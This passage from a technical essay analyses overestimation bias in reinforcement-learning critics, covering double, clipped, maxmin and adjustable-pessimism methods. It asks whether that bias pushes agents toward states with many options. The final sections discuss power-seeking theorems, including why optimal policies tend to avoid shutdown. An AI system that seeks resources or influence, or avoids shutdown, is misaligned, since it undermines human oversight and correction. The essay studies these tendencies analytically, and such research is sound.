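Many systems that do gather new data train on each record many times. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this repetition can inflate values. A network for Atari games typically shares most of its layers across states but has a separate output for each action. Raising an action's value in one state therefore raises its value in similar states, including the state that follows.

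Suppose a record shows a reward r = 1 for action a, with nothing of value afterwards, so the correct value is 1. The target is 1 plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. If that estimate is also for a and rises by the same amount as Q, the estimate being updated, each full update replaces Q with 1 + γQ. With γ = 0.99 and both estimates starting at 0, Q reaches 9.6 after ten updates and 63 after a hundred, and it approaches r/(1 − γ) = 100. Trying a in the next state and receiving nothing would interrupt this growth, so the damage depends on how many updates the system makes between new experiences.

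In the game *Alien*, Chen, Wang and colleagues counted how often the highest-rated next action matched the recorded action. With 18 actions and batches of 32 records, unrelated choices would match about 1.8 times per batch, and the observed counts were consistently higher. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because an action that is right in one frame is often right in the next. Their mechanism also favours rewarded actions, whether or not the state offers many options.

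Ostrovski and colleagues tested reuse more directly. Partway through training, they stopped adding to the buffer of one million records and let the agent keep learning from it. The agent started with a trained network, but its performance collapsed in most of the games shown. In their paired experiment, more updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, so too little training was not the cause.

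A system can instead use new experience to correct its values explicitly. In *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues (2021) compared the critic's predictions with the returns from about 5,000 recent steps. If the predictions were too high, they changed a setting to lower all later targets, which allowed more updates per step. However, a single setting can correct the average error without removing the relative bias.

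### Approximation error that more data do not remove

An agent that keeps visiting an overvalued state may still fail to correct its estimate of that state's value. Bootstrapping carries over any error in the estimate for the next state, so a visit can even make a correct estimate wrong.

When values are stored in a table, visits to later states eventually correct the overestimate. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020), which introduced the term "corrective feedback", showed that this correction can fail with a neural network. Its example is a tree with seven states and rewards only at the four end states. Every episode passes through the root but reaches only one end state, so the states whose errors matter most get the fewest updates. Because the network links its estimates for similar states, frequent updates near the root can also make the estimates at the end states less accurate.

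They then trained a small network on problems whose true values they could calculate, and supplied every possible transition so that missing data could not cause the error. When the training data followed the current policy, the average error fell quickly and then levelled off well above zero, although the network could represent the correct values. In another test, the error in the states the policy visited most tended to grow for long periods of training. Changing how often each transition appeared in training raised the final success rate by 50% over SAC on a set of robot tasks.

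Kumar and colleagues also proved that, in a family of problems with 2ᴴ states, the number of steps Q-learning needs can grow at least in proportion to γ⁻ᴴ. This bound is exponential in H but weak at the usual discount factors. With γ = 0.99 and H = 100, γ⁻ᴴ is only about 2.7.

Wagenbach and Sabatelli give a more recent example of a large error that experience did not remove. They trained DQN for 400 episodes to balance a pole, with a reward of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps per episode. With γ = 0.999, the critic overestimated the value of the starting state by 1,459, when the correct value was about 181. Even balancing the pole forever would have been worth 1,000, so every completed episode had a return far below the estimate. With γ = 0.97, the overestimate was 3.47. The agent balanced the pole about equally well with either γ, which suggests that the error at γ = 0.999 was nearly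 the same for both actions.

### Late, rare and changing rewards

A late reward delays correction because its effect has to pass back through the intermediate estimates. With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate takes about ten visits to adjust to a change in the next one. If the reward comes ten moves after the start and the system learns only from its latest moves, a correction takes about 100 episodes to reach the starting estimate.

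When rewards are rare, one lucky result can keep an action's estimated value too high for a long time. Suppose an action loses 1 point per try and has a 0.5% chance of earning 150 points, so it loses 0.25 points on average. If it first earns the 150 points on the twentieth try, its average result is then 6.5 points, and the average stays above zero until the 150th try even if it never earns them again.

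Weak reward signals also obstruct learning in experiments. On a problem with sparse rewards, Kumar and colleagues again supplied every transition, but returns stayed low and the error often rose sharply. *Maxmin Q-learning* added noise to Mountain Car, where the agent loses 1 per step until it drives a car out of a valley. When the noise had a standard deviation of 50, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps. Double Q-learning sometimes needed more than 400 steps even after many episodes, so overestimation was not the only difficulty.

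Neither experiment changed the rewards during training. If a state's reward drops from 1 to 0, an estimate with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 halves in about seven visits, while a plain average of 1,000 earlier results takes another 1,000 visits to halve. If rewards keep changing faster than the estimates can adjust, the estimates will always be out of date. They will be too high for states that have become worse and too low for states that have become better, so changing rewards alone would not inflate the values of option-rich states in particular.

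### Whether a temporary overestimate can leave a lasting mark

Suppose an option-rich state is worth 0.3 and a plainer state is worth 0.5. The agent first overestimates the option-rich state and visits it a hundred times, until its estimate falls to 0.3. If the critic's estimate for the plainer state is still correct at 0.5, the agent moves there and the overestimate has no lasting effect. If bad luck has left that estimate at 0.2, the agent stays where it is, but it would have stayed even without the overestimate, since 0.3 is more than 0.2. When values are stored in a table, the lasting mistake therefore comes from underestimating the alternative.

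With a neural network, the detour can itself do harm. While the agent is away from the plainer state, records of that state gradually leave the replay buffer. Updates for other states can then change the plainer state's estimated value, with no data to correct it. Chen, Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that networks trained heavily on early experience adapt poorly later.

An actor adds another way for the mistake to persist, because it stores the agent's action probabilities separately from the critic's value estimates. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) models agents that learn without a critic and finds that the learning signal against a flawed action is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability of taking that action. At q = 0.99, the signal is only 4% as strong as it is at its peak, q = 0.5. If a temporary overestimate had made an action nearly certain, this kind of correction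 would be slow, and training might end before it finished. If similar actions that succeed kept slightly reinforcing the flawed one, the flaw could become permanent.

A temporary overestimate can therefore have a lasting effect only if something else preserves it, such as a network that loses accuracy about states it rarely visits, an actor that has almost stopped trying alternatives, or an early end to training. Premise 3 fails for a system that keeps exploring and stores its values in a table. It is plausible for systems that learn offline or reuse data heavily, but the errors that persist there often favour untried, extreme or previously rewarded actions, which need not lead to states with many options.

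## What double, clipped and ensemble estimates do to the ranking of states

Premise 5 is that developers train capable systems with overestimating critics despite the known remedies. Most papers evaluate a remedy by how much it lowers the average overestimate. But a choice between two states depends on their relative bias, and a method can bring the average error to zero while still overestimating one state and underestimating another.

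### Five targets from the same estimates

Suppose the next state has three actions, each truly worth 1, and the system keeps two critics with these estimates:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Critic 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Leaving out the reward and the discount factor, Q-learning with critic 1 alone has a target of 1.3.

Double Q-learning updates one of the two critics at random at each step. To update critic 1, it finds the action that critic 1 rates highest, which is left, and takes critic 2's estimate of that action, which is 0.8. The target is

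r + γ Q₂(s′, argmax Q₁(s′, a′))

where argmax means the action with the highest estimate. The critics swap roles when critic 2 is due for an update. In Q-learning, a lucky error both gets an action chosen and inflates its value. Double Q-learning breaks that link, provided that the two critics' errors are independent.

Double DQN trains only one network. The current network selects the action, and the target network, an older copy, evaluates it. If the current network selects left and the copy rates left at 1.25, the target is 1.25. The method removes only the part of the error that has changed since the last copy.

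TD3, the method that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed, has an actor that learns to choose actions with high estimates from critic 1. The target for both critics is the lower of their two estimates of the actor's next action:

r + γ min(Q₁(s′, π(s′)), Q₂(s′, π(s′)))

TD3 uses a clipped double estimate, the lower of two critics' values for the action the actor picks. If the actor picks left, which critic 1 rates at 1.3 and critic 2 at 0.8, the target is 0.8, as in Double Q-learning. If critic 2 had rated left at 1.5, Double Q-learning would have used 1.5 and TD3 would have used 1.3. Clipping therefore removes any overestimate beyond critic 1's own.

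Fujimoto and colleagues first tried the two earlier methods with an actor. The Double DQN target helped little because the actor changed so slowly that the current network and its copy stayed nearly alike. Using two actors with two critics worked better but still produced overestimates, because both critics learned from the same replay buffer and from each other's estimates.

*Maxmin Q-learning* keeps N critics. It takes the lowest estimate of each action, which gives 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in the example, and then the highest of these, 1.0:

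r + γ max min Qᵢ(s′, a′)

The maximum over actions still raises the target. Maxmin offsets this by taking a minimum over critics, which lowers the target, and the number of critics determines the balance between the two effects.

### Double estimates when actions differ in value

If all the actions are equally good and the critics' errors are independent and average zero, a single Double Q-learning target is unbiased, because critic 1's choice of action carries no information about critic 2's error. This holds whether a state has two actions or eight, so the bias between two such states is also zero.

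When the actions differ in value, critic 1 sometimes picks a worse one, and the target falls below the best action's value. In the earlier example, action a is worth 1, action b is worth 0.9, and every estimate is either 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. Critic 1 picks b in a quarter of cases, so the double estimate averages 0.975. If there are seven actions worth 0.9 rather than just b, critic 1 picks a worse action in almost half of cases.

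| Target | Bias with one worse action | Bias with seven worse actions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate from one critic | +0.075 | +0.149 |
| Double estimate | −0.025 | −0.050 |

The plain maximum favours the state with more actions by 0.074. The double estimate reverses this bias and shrinks it, favouring the state with fewer actions by 0.025.

This underestimate is an error only if the critic should estimate the value of the best policy. An agent that always takes the action with critic 1's highest estimate receives 0.975 on average, so the double estimate is correct for that policy. The double estimate works like the reserved payoff in the simulation of American options.

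### How much the critics share

Independent errors are hard to obtain. Suppose the two critics' errors for the same action are normally distributed with the same spread and a correlation of ρ, while errors for different actions are independent. For the action with critic 1's highest estimate, critic 2's average error is then ρ times critic 1's. When the actions are equally good, the double estimate therefore has ρ times the plain maximum's bias and ρ times its relative bias. With errors of standard deviation 1 and ρ = 0.9, the bias falls only from 0.56 to 0.51 for two actions and from 1.42 to 1.28 for eight.

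This matches what Nagarajan and colleagues found when they varied how much the two estimators share. Their method, Deep Double Q-learning, trains two value functions, each of which evaluates the action with the highest value under the other. In the standard version, the two functions share all the hidden layers of one network but have separate output layers. The method overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of 57 Atari games and scored better in 47. Averaged over the middle half of the results, its score relative to humans was 31% higher than Double DQN's.

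Making the two functions more separate reduced overestimation. A version with more separate layers overestimated less than the standard one, and a version with two entirely separate networks often underestimated. The estimates fell again when Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each function its own replay buffer. They ruled out the possibility that the standard method overestimates less than Double DQN only because it updates less often. With twice as many updates, it still overestimated less, although its scores fell.

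Lower estimates did not always improve performance. The version with separate networks scored 23% above Double DQN, a smaller gain than either version with shared layers achieved, and adding separate buffers to it substantially harmed performance. Separate functions must each learn from less data or without shared features. Designers therefore have a reason to keep some correlation between the functions, even though this leaves some relative bias.

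Like the earlier Atari measurements, these are averages over the states visited, so they can't show whether states with many near-equal actions gained more than others.

### What the minimum does to states with few and many options

*Maxmin Q-learning* gives an exact formula for the bias of one target. It assumes that all M actions in the next state have the same true value, and that the errors of all N critics are independent and uniformly distributed between −τ and τ. The bias is

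γτ(1 − 2t), where t = ∏ k/(k + 1/N) for k = 1 to M

The proof extends the one for Thrun and Schwartz's formula. It rescales every error to lie between 0 and 1. For one action, the lowest of the N errors exceeds x with probability (1 − x)ᴺ. The highest of M such minimums is below x with probability [1 − (1 − x)ᴺ]ᴹ. Integrating this probability from 0 to 1 gives t, so the highest minimum averages 1 − t. Undoing the rescaling gives 2τ(1 − t) − τ = τ(1 − 2t), and the target multiplies this by γ.

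With one critic, t is 1/(M + 1), and the formula reduces to Thrun and Schwartz's. In units of γτ, the bias is then 0.33 for two actions and 0.78 for eight. With two critics, it is −0.07 for two actions and 0.40 for eight. The second critic lowers both values by about 0.4, so the gap between them barely changes, from 0.44 to 0.47.

*Maxmin Q-learning* recommends choosing N so that t is close to one half, which makes the bias nearly zero. But the right N depends on the number of actions. Two critics are slightly too many for two actions, while eight actions need between three and four. A system that uses the same N everywhere therefore can't be unbiased both at states with two actions and at states with eight.

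TD3 applies the minimum after the choice instead of before it, and this order matters. The following derivation is not from Fujimoto and colleagues' paper. It keeps Maxmin's assumptions and treats the actor as if it always found the action that critic 1 rates highest. After rescaling, critic 1's error for that action is the highest of M uniform errors, which exceeds x with probability 1 − xᴹ. Critic 2's error for the same action is an ordinary uniform error and exceeds x with probability 1 − x. The lower of the two exceeds x only if both do, so its mean is

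∫₀¹ (1 − xᴹ)(1 − x) dx = 1/2 − 1/((M + 1)(M + 2))

Undoing the rescaling gives a bias of −2/((M + 1)(M + 2)), again in units of γτ. This is −0.17 for two actions and −0.02 for eight. The table compares the methods, and its last column is calculated from unrounded values.

| Target | Two actions | Eight actions | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Double Q-learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
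| TD3 | −0.17 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Maxmin, two critics | −0.07 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Maxmin, four critics | −0.42 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Maxmin, eight critics | −0.67 | −0.44 | 0.23 |

TD3 removes about two thirds of the relative bias. The remaining bias still favours the state with eight actions, even though the critic underestimates both states. With more actions, the action critic 1 rates highest has a larger positive error, so critic 2's estimate is nearly always the lower one and the target is close to an unbiased double estimate. The minimum more often includes a negative error from either critic when there are fewer actions.

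SAC also uses the lower of two estimates, but it can treat option-rich states quite differently. Its actor is trained to raise both the lower of the two critics' estimates and the entropy (Hwang and Hong, 2025, *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods*). This favors actions to which both critics assign high values. If training produces such an action, the estimation error is close to Maxmin's with two critics, and most of the relative bias remains.

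These figures are for one update with independent errors. If the critics made identical errors, taking the minimum would change nothing, and TD3 and Maxmin would both have the values in the first row of the table. TD3's critics share their data and targets, so its relative bias in practice probably lies between 0.14 and 0.44. With continuous actions, M is roughly the number of distinct alternatives whose errors are nearly independent.

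### When the state with more options is also less certain

Assuming equal error sizes ignores half of premise 2, which concerns states that are poorly sampled as well as option-rich. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the average minimum of several random values falls as their variance rises, so clipping should favour states whose estimates are more certain. They consider this a benefit because it leads to safer policy updates.

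The remark is right for a single fixed action. The lower of two independent uniform errors averages −τ/3, so a state with only one action loses value in proportion to its uncertainty. The table shows that this penalty shrinks or reverses when the actor can choose among several actions. Under TD3's rule, the penalty is 0.17τ with two actions and 0.02τ with eight, so an uncertain state with many near-equal options loses almost no value. Under Maxmin with two critics, the eight-action state gains 0.40τ, so greater uncertainty still makes it look better.

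To see how both properties combine, suppose a system visits a two-action state and an eight-action state 480 times each and divides each state's visits evenly among its actions. Each action has 240 samples in the first state and 60 in the second. *Maxmin Q-learning* shows that if N critics split n samples of an action evenly, τ is √(3σ²N/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the samples. The errors in the eight-action state are therefore twice as large. The table gives the bias before discounting for σ = 10, still assuming equally good actions and independent uniform errors. The relative bias is again calculated from unrounded values.

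| Target | Two actions | Eight actions | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 0.37 | 1.74 | +1.37 |
| TD3 | −0.26 | −0.07 | +0.19 |
| Maxmin, two critics | −0.11 | 1.27 | +1.37 |
| Maxmin, four critics | −0.94 | −0.26 | +0.69 |
| Maxmin, six critics | −1.60 | −1.62 | −0.03 |
| Maxmin, ten critics | −2.59 | −3.78 | −1.20 |

Two Maxmin critics lower both estimates by about half a point and leave the relative bias unchanged. A second critic would slightly reduce that bias, but splitting the data makes each critic noisier, which offsets the reduction. Adding more critics eventually reverses the bias, and with ten the agent would avoid the eight-action state, because taking the minimum of many estimates lowers the value most where the estimates are noisiest.

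With six critics, the two biases are almost equal, but both states are underestimated by 1.6. An agent would choose correctly between the two states but would end the episode too readily if it had that option, because a terminal state has no such error. The number of critics that removes the relative bias between ordinary states can therefore differ from the number that removes the bias against ending an episode.

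### Why Double Q-learning falls further behind as arms are added

*Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* tested several of these methods on the single state with 20 to 80 arms, all worth 0, where plain Q-learning's overestimates had grown with the number of arms. Every method in the table except Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates. Averaged Q-learning uses their mean, and action intersection is the paper's own method.

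| Method | 20 arms | 80 arms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 24.64 | 39.60 | +14.96 |
| Averaged Q-learning | 17.37 | 24.64 | +7.27 |
| Maxmin | 4.47 | 12.19 | +7.72 |
| Action intersection, K = 2 | −8.79 | −34.90 | −26.11 |
| Double Q-learning | −27.37 | −53.48 | −26.11 |

The difference estimates the relative bias between a state with 80 arms and one with 20, although no agent in the experiment chose between two such states. Averaging and Maxmin roughly halve the difference found with Q-learning. Double Q-learning reverses its sign and makes it larger in magnitude, so an agent using Double Q-learning would strongly prefer the state with fewer options.

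This looks inconsistent with the calculation that one double estimate of equally good actions is unbiased. The paper's explanation is that the two tables differ more when there are more arms, so the arm valued highest in one table may have an abnormally low value in the other. But larger differences alone would not produce a bias, because if the tables were independent, the value in the other table would be abnormally high just as often.

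The likely reason is that the agent's choices make the tables dependent. In this experiment the agent mostly pulls the arm with the highest average over both tables. If an arm's estimate is too high in both tables, the agent pulls it again and the new results lower the estimates. If the estimate is too high in table A but too low in table B, the arm's average is unremarkable, so the agent rarely pulls it. The arm can then remain the highest in table A, so table A's targets keep using table B's estimate for it, which is too low.

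A case with two arms shows the effect. Each arm gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and tables A and B each start with one independent result per arm. Table B's value for the arm with the higher value in table A then averages 0. Now the agent pulls the arm with the higher combined value once more and averages the result into one of the two tables at random. Over all possible cases, the first average changes from 0 to −3/64, about −0.05. If the agent had chosen the arm at random, it would have stayed at 0.

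In the experiment this can happen thousands of times, and the errors accumulate as they did for plain Q-learning. If the estimates have settled, −27.37 and −53.48 correspond to errors of about −1.4 and −2.7 per step, on rewards with a standard deviation of 10. More arms probably make the errors worse because each arm has fewer samples and the agent less often pulls the arm that table A rates highest.

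The same experiment shows the limits of the one-update formulas. With equal error sizes, Maxmin's formula predicts that with 20 arms, two critics overestimate 68% as much as one critic does, and with 80 arms, 82% as much. The measured figures are 18% and 31%. The agent's choices affect the errors here too, and the rewards are normally distributed instead of uniform.

### Choosing from a short list

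Action intersection falls between Double Q-learning and a plain maximum. It takes the K actions with the highest estimates from one critic, and uses the other critic's highest estimate among those actions as the target. In the three-action example with K = 2, critic 1's top two actions are left and right, and critic 2's higher estimate for these is 1.0. The method is the same as Double Q-learning when K = 1, and uses the second critic's plain maximum when K equals the number of actions.

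Raising K moves the bias from negative to positive. With 40 arms, the highest estimate was −20.14 at K = 2, −2.35 at K = 4, +3.93 at K = 5 and +15.27 at K = 8. The paper proves that some K makes the estimate nearly unbiased, and in the experiment the best K rose from 3 with 20 arms to 6 with 80. The best K hardly changed with the amount of noise in the rewards, which makes the method easier to tune.

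Using the same K in every state would still leave a relative bias. At K = 5, the estimate is +3.93 with 40 arms and −7.96 with 80, so the state with fewer arms looks better by almost 12. Setting K by the number of actions in each state might remove most of this difference in the tabular case. Choosing K would be harder in states where the number of near-equal actions is unknown or the actions share errors.

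The paper also combined the method with neural networks and tested it on six small games. In Asterix, its average return was at least 53% higher than that of the other methods. This suggests that tuning the bias can improve play, but it does not show how the errors varied between states.

### The cost of pessimism

Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimates to overestimates because the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so those errors do not spread through the policy. But avoiding those actions also leaves the underestimates uncorrected, as in the hot stove effect.

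Suppose an action is worth 1.0, the critics estimate it at 1.1 and 0.7, and the only alternative has a known value of 0.8. An agent that uses the lower estimate takes the alternative and may never learn that the action is better. An agent that uses the average, 0.9, tries the action and soon learns its value. Clipping therefore replaces overestimates, which experience tends to correct, with underestimates that can last because the agent avoids the action. Double Q-learning produced this kind of lasting error in the earlier problem with eight noisy actions.

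Cetin and Celiktutan cite work by Ciosek and colleagues (2019) as evidence that methods based on the minimum explore poorly because they underestimate values. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* similarly argues that when critics disagree because they lack data, the agent should visit the state instead of avoiding it.

The effect is weaker in TD3 than in SAC because TD3 trains its actor using only one of its two critics. If critic 2's estimate for an action is too low, that error cannot directly make the actor less likely to choose the action. It can still steer the agent away from the state where the action is taken, because it lowers the targets for the states that lead there.

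*A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan, 2024) shows that a pessimistic critic's error follows the same kind of recursion as the values. Each state adds its own penalty to the discounted errors of the states that follow, so underestimation accumulates just as maximization bias does. This can bias the agent toward short episodes and familiar regions.

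Whether clipping helps or hurts depends on the task. Nauman and colleagues ran each method ten times and found that a pessimistic algorithm did much better on Humanoid, a simulated walking task with a complex body, while an optimistic one did much better on Hopper.

### Adjusting the amount of pessimism

For two critics, the minimum can be rewritten as

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − ½|Q₁ − Q₂|

The clipped estimate, the smaller of two critics' values, equals their average minus half the difference between them. Replacing the fixed ½ with a variable β makes clipping the special case β = ½. Cetin and Celiktutan's Generalized Pessimism Learning adjusts β during training, assuming that the critics are unbiased for the recorded actions. It raises β if the targets are higher on average than the critics' predictions for those actions, and lowers β if they are lower. With this method, SAC reached a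 score of 5,000 on Humanoid in fewer than 100,000 steps, more than nine times faster than ordinary SAC.

Other methods use different signals to set the level of pessimism. Nauman and colleagues set aside some of the agent's experience and choose the level that gives the smallest prediction errors on it, because the critic's errors would look too small on data it was trained on. On 20 tasks with ten runs each, their method had the lowest approximation error of the methods they compared and improved performance. Tactical Optimism and Pessimism, an earlier method they discuss, tries several fixed levels of pessimism and favours whichever gives the most reward per episode.

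Adjusting β corrects the average error much better than it corrects the difference in bias between states. Suppose the agent picks the action with the highest average over two critics, all the actions are equally good, and all the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. The mean error in the highest average is 0.40 for two actions and 1.01 for eight. The critics' mean disagreement about the chosen action is 1.13 in both states, because the sum and the difference of two such errors are independent. Subtracting β times this disagreement, with β = ½, gives biases of −0.17 and +0.44. Changing β shifts both biases by the same amount, so the gap stays at 0.61.

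Changing β changes the relative bias between the two states only if the critics disagree more in one than in the other. If the errors in the eight-action state are twice as large, a β of 1.43 makes the two biases equal, but both values are then about 1.2 too low. Learned pessimism would settle on a β well below 1.43, because it adjusts β to bring the average bias to zero. If the agent spends most of its time in states with few near-equal actions, the average bias can be zero while the option-rich states are still overestimated.

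Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of error because, as *CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out, it cannot detect errors that the critics share. If both critics wrongly predict the same reward in an unfamiliar room, they agree, and no value of β lowers their estimate.

### Whether newer critics still need clipping

Larger networks and better regularization, which keeps a network from fitting noise in its data, could make the errors so small that clipping becomes unnecessary. *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, published in January 2026, cites a 2024 study by Nauman and colleagues that found regularization reduced overestimation by reducing overfitting. Its own method uses a single critic, regularized with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network in training) and layer normalization (rescaling the signals within each layer), and performed competitively with methods that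 use several critics.

This is evidence that a system can do without the second critic, but the method is still pessimistic. Its critic predicts a distribution for the next target, and training subtracts a multiple of that distribution's standard deviation. The penalty reflects noise in rewards, transitions and the policy instead of disagreement between critics. More data would not remove the penalty from a state with truly random outcomes, so the method makes the agent averse to risk. It could lower the value of an option-rich state with noisy outcomes, even a thoroughly sampled one.

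Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, made methods that already clip more pessimistic by subtracting a multiple of the critics' standard deviation from their minimum estimate. At the best of four settings, this raised scores by an average of 18.5% over TD3 and 18.8% over SAC on six simulated movement tasks. These figures average the best scores of five runs, so they are less reliable than averages of final scores, but they suggest that clipping alone was not too pessimistic for most of these tasks.

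Hwang and Hong replace the minimum with a mixture. They train an extra network to predict a value near the bottom of the range of estimates for a state's recorded actions, and they give this low value a fixed weight in the target. This could increase the preference for option-rich states. Suppose the weight is 0.1 and two states each offer the actor an action worth 1. In the first state, the other recorded actions are also worth about 1, so the low value is about 1 and the target hardly changes. In the second, the others are worth 0, so the low value is close to 0 and the target falls to about 0.9. The mixture therefore penalizes the state with few good actions, even though maximization bias is greatest in states with many.

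*CARE-VI*, from September 2026, combines separate evaluation with clipping. Two critics rank sampled actions, with a penalty for disagreement, and a third evaluates the selected action, with its value capped at the average of the first two critics' estimates. Because the third critic plays no part in the ranking, this should limit the relative bias much as TD3 does if the errors are independent. The method adds part of the resulting correction to the targets of existing algorithms, and it had the highest average return in all twelve combinations of three algorithms and four tasks.

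All four of these recent methods keep some form of pessimism, so their results don't show that a large, well-regularized critic could work without it. A direct test would train the same large critic with and without pessimism and compare its errors in states with few and many near-equal actions. Comparing average returns would not be enough, because a method may improve them while still ranking some option-rich states too high.

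## Whether overvalued states are the ones that give resources and influence

Premise 4 is that the states a critic overvalues are the ones that give flexibility, resources or influence. These three properties differ from one another and from having many actions. A state gives flexibility if many distinct futures can be reached from it. Resources, such as money, energy or computing time, make more futures reachable later. Influence is the ability to change what happens, including to others.

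An agent in a corridor with ten doors that all open into the same room has ten actions but no real choice. A second agent can only pick up a master key, which takes it to a hall with ten different rooms. It has one action but a great deal of power. A third agent has a budget with forty possible uses and has tried each of them 1,000 times, so its critic's value estimates are accurate despite the many options.

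To compare the maximization bias in these cases, suppose that all destinations are equally good for the agent's task, returns have normal noise with standard deviation σ, and the agent has tried each door or room five times.

When a state has ten doors that all lead to the same room, a critic that averages the returns separately for each door makes independent errors, and the highest of its ten estimates is too high by 0.69σ on average. The critic then overvalues a state that gives the agent no power. There is no such bias if the critic uses a single estimate of the room's value for all ten doors, because the doors then share its error.

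The master key has only one action, so no bias arises there. But the critic overestimates the hall by 0.69σ, and with a discount factor of 0.9, 0.62σ of this carries back to the key. The budget has a bias of only 0.07σ, because the critic has so much data on each use.

### Measuring usefulness for many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Each goal is a reward function R, which pays the agent for every state it visits, including the one it is in now. V∗ is the highest return the agent can get from state s under R. Their measure averages this over a chosen distribution of reward functions:

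POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V∗(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives the current state's reward whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the sum of later rewards into a weighted average, which stops POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose every state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If the agent can instead move to any of k rooms and stay there, it will go to the best one, and POWER is k/(k + 1), which is 0.67 for two rooms and 0.89 for eight. POWER is lower if the agent can't stay in some of the rooms. In an example by Turner and colleagues, the agent can remain in one of two places but can visit the other only every second step, so POWER is 0.59 at γ = 0.9 instead of 0.67.

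| Situation | Actions | POWER at γ = 0.9 | Maximization bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten doors to one room | 10 | 0.50 | 0 or 0.69σ |
| Master key to ten rooms | 1 | 0.87 | 0.62σ |
| Budget with forty familiar uses | 40 | 0.98 | 0.07σ |

Only the master key fits premise 4, because it has both high POWER and a large bias. The doors can have a large bias without any POWER, and the budget has the most POWER but hardly any bias.

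### When POWER and bias rise together

The expression k/(k + 1) also appeared in the proof of Thrun and Schwartz's formula, as the average of the highest of k uniform draws. This gives an exact link between POWER and maximization bias in one special case. If k rooms are equally good for the agent's task and the critic's errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, the bias is

2ε(POWER − 1/2)

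The bias is 0.33ε with two rooms and 0.78ε with eight, so the more POWER a state has, the more the critic overvalues it. POWER and the bias are both averages of a maximum over k independent draws. For POWER, the draws are the rewards that different goals would assign to the rooms, while for the bias they are the critic's errors about a single goal. This is the best argument for premise 4.

The link between POWER and bias disappears if the task rewards one of the eight rooms much more than the others. The hall still has a POWER of 0.89, because other goals would favour other rooms, but it has almost no bias, because no other room is nearly as good as the best one. Money likewise has high POWER but little bias when one purchase is clearly best for the agent's goal.

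Premise 4 also partly conflicts with premise 2, which locates the largest errors at poorly sampled states. Turner and colleagues point out that a lottery ticket buyer does not have the power to win just because some policy would choose the winning ticket. They describe an environment with two branches and a vast number of actions. On the left branch, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right branch, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth and all the rest to a fifth.

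With uniform rewards, an agent that knows every action has a POWER of 0.75 on the right and 0.67 on the left. A learner that has tried a few thousand actions on the right will almost certainly have found only the fifth final state. For that learner, the right branch is worth 0.5 on average, so the left branch gives it more usable power. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER based on the policies an agent can find, and this version rises as the agent learns. An agent drawn to options by critic error would therefore often collect options it does not yet know how to use.

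### How the description of a state affects the count

POWER depends on what we count as a different state. A robot that has been switched off normally has only one future. But suppose the state includes a log of every command the agent sends, even those the robot ignores because it is off. Each new sequence of commands then leads to a different state, so the futures form a tree with the same number of branches at every state. If every state in this tree has an independent reward, POWER is the same before and after the robot is switched off. The same would be true of a chatbot whose state is the full transcript, if its messages still counted after the customer left.

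Adding a log raises the POWER of being switched off without changing what the robot can do, so POWER partly reflects the choices of whoever wrote the model. If we consider only reward functions that ignore the log, being switched off has low POWER again. We could justify this restriction by arguing that realistic goals concern what happens in the world, but the result would then depend on a judgment about which goals are plausible.

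The description also affects critic error, and can do so in the opposite direction. Once the robot is off, every command has the same true value. If the software treats being off as an ordinary state and the critic keeps a separate noisy estimate for each command, maximization bias makes being off look better than it is. If shutdown ends the episode, its future value is fixed at zero and the bias makes continuing look better. The same bias could therefore make an agent seek shutdown in one implementation and avoid it in another.

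### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues asked whether optimal policies tend to lead to states with high POWER, where "tend" means that a result holds for most ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, illustrates this with a simplified version of Pac-Man. The game can end with a cherry, an apple or death by a ghost, and these endings have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit has the highest in the other four. If an order favours death, swapping death's reward with the cherry's makes it favour the cherry, and swapping death's reward with the apple's makes it favour the apple.

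The general theorems use the same kind of symmetry. A future counts as worthwhile if it is best under some reward function. State s contains a copy of state s′ if swapping the labels of pairs of states can turn every worthwhile future from s′ into a future from s. Turner and colleagues prove that the number of reward permutations that give s more POWER than s′ is then at least as large as the number that give it less. This holds at every discount factor and for any starting distribution of bounded rewards.

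They prove a similar result about optimal actions. If the futures after one action contain a copy of those after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many permutations as the second. This requires that the agent can reach the states that follow each action only by taking that action first.

Such exact symmetries are rare. When γ = 1, only the long-run average reward matters, and a looser condition is enough. This condition involves only the states or loops of states where the agent can settle. Shutdown is one such state, so if there are several other places to settle, most permutations of the rewards make it optimal to settle in one of those instead. The agent cannot leave shutdown once it enters, so these optimal policies avoid it.

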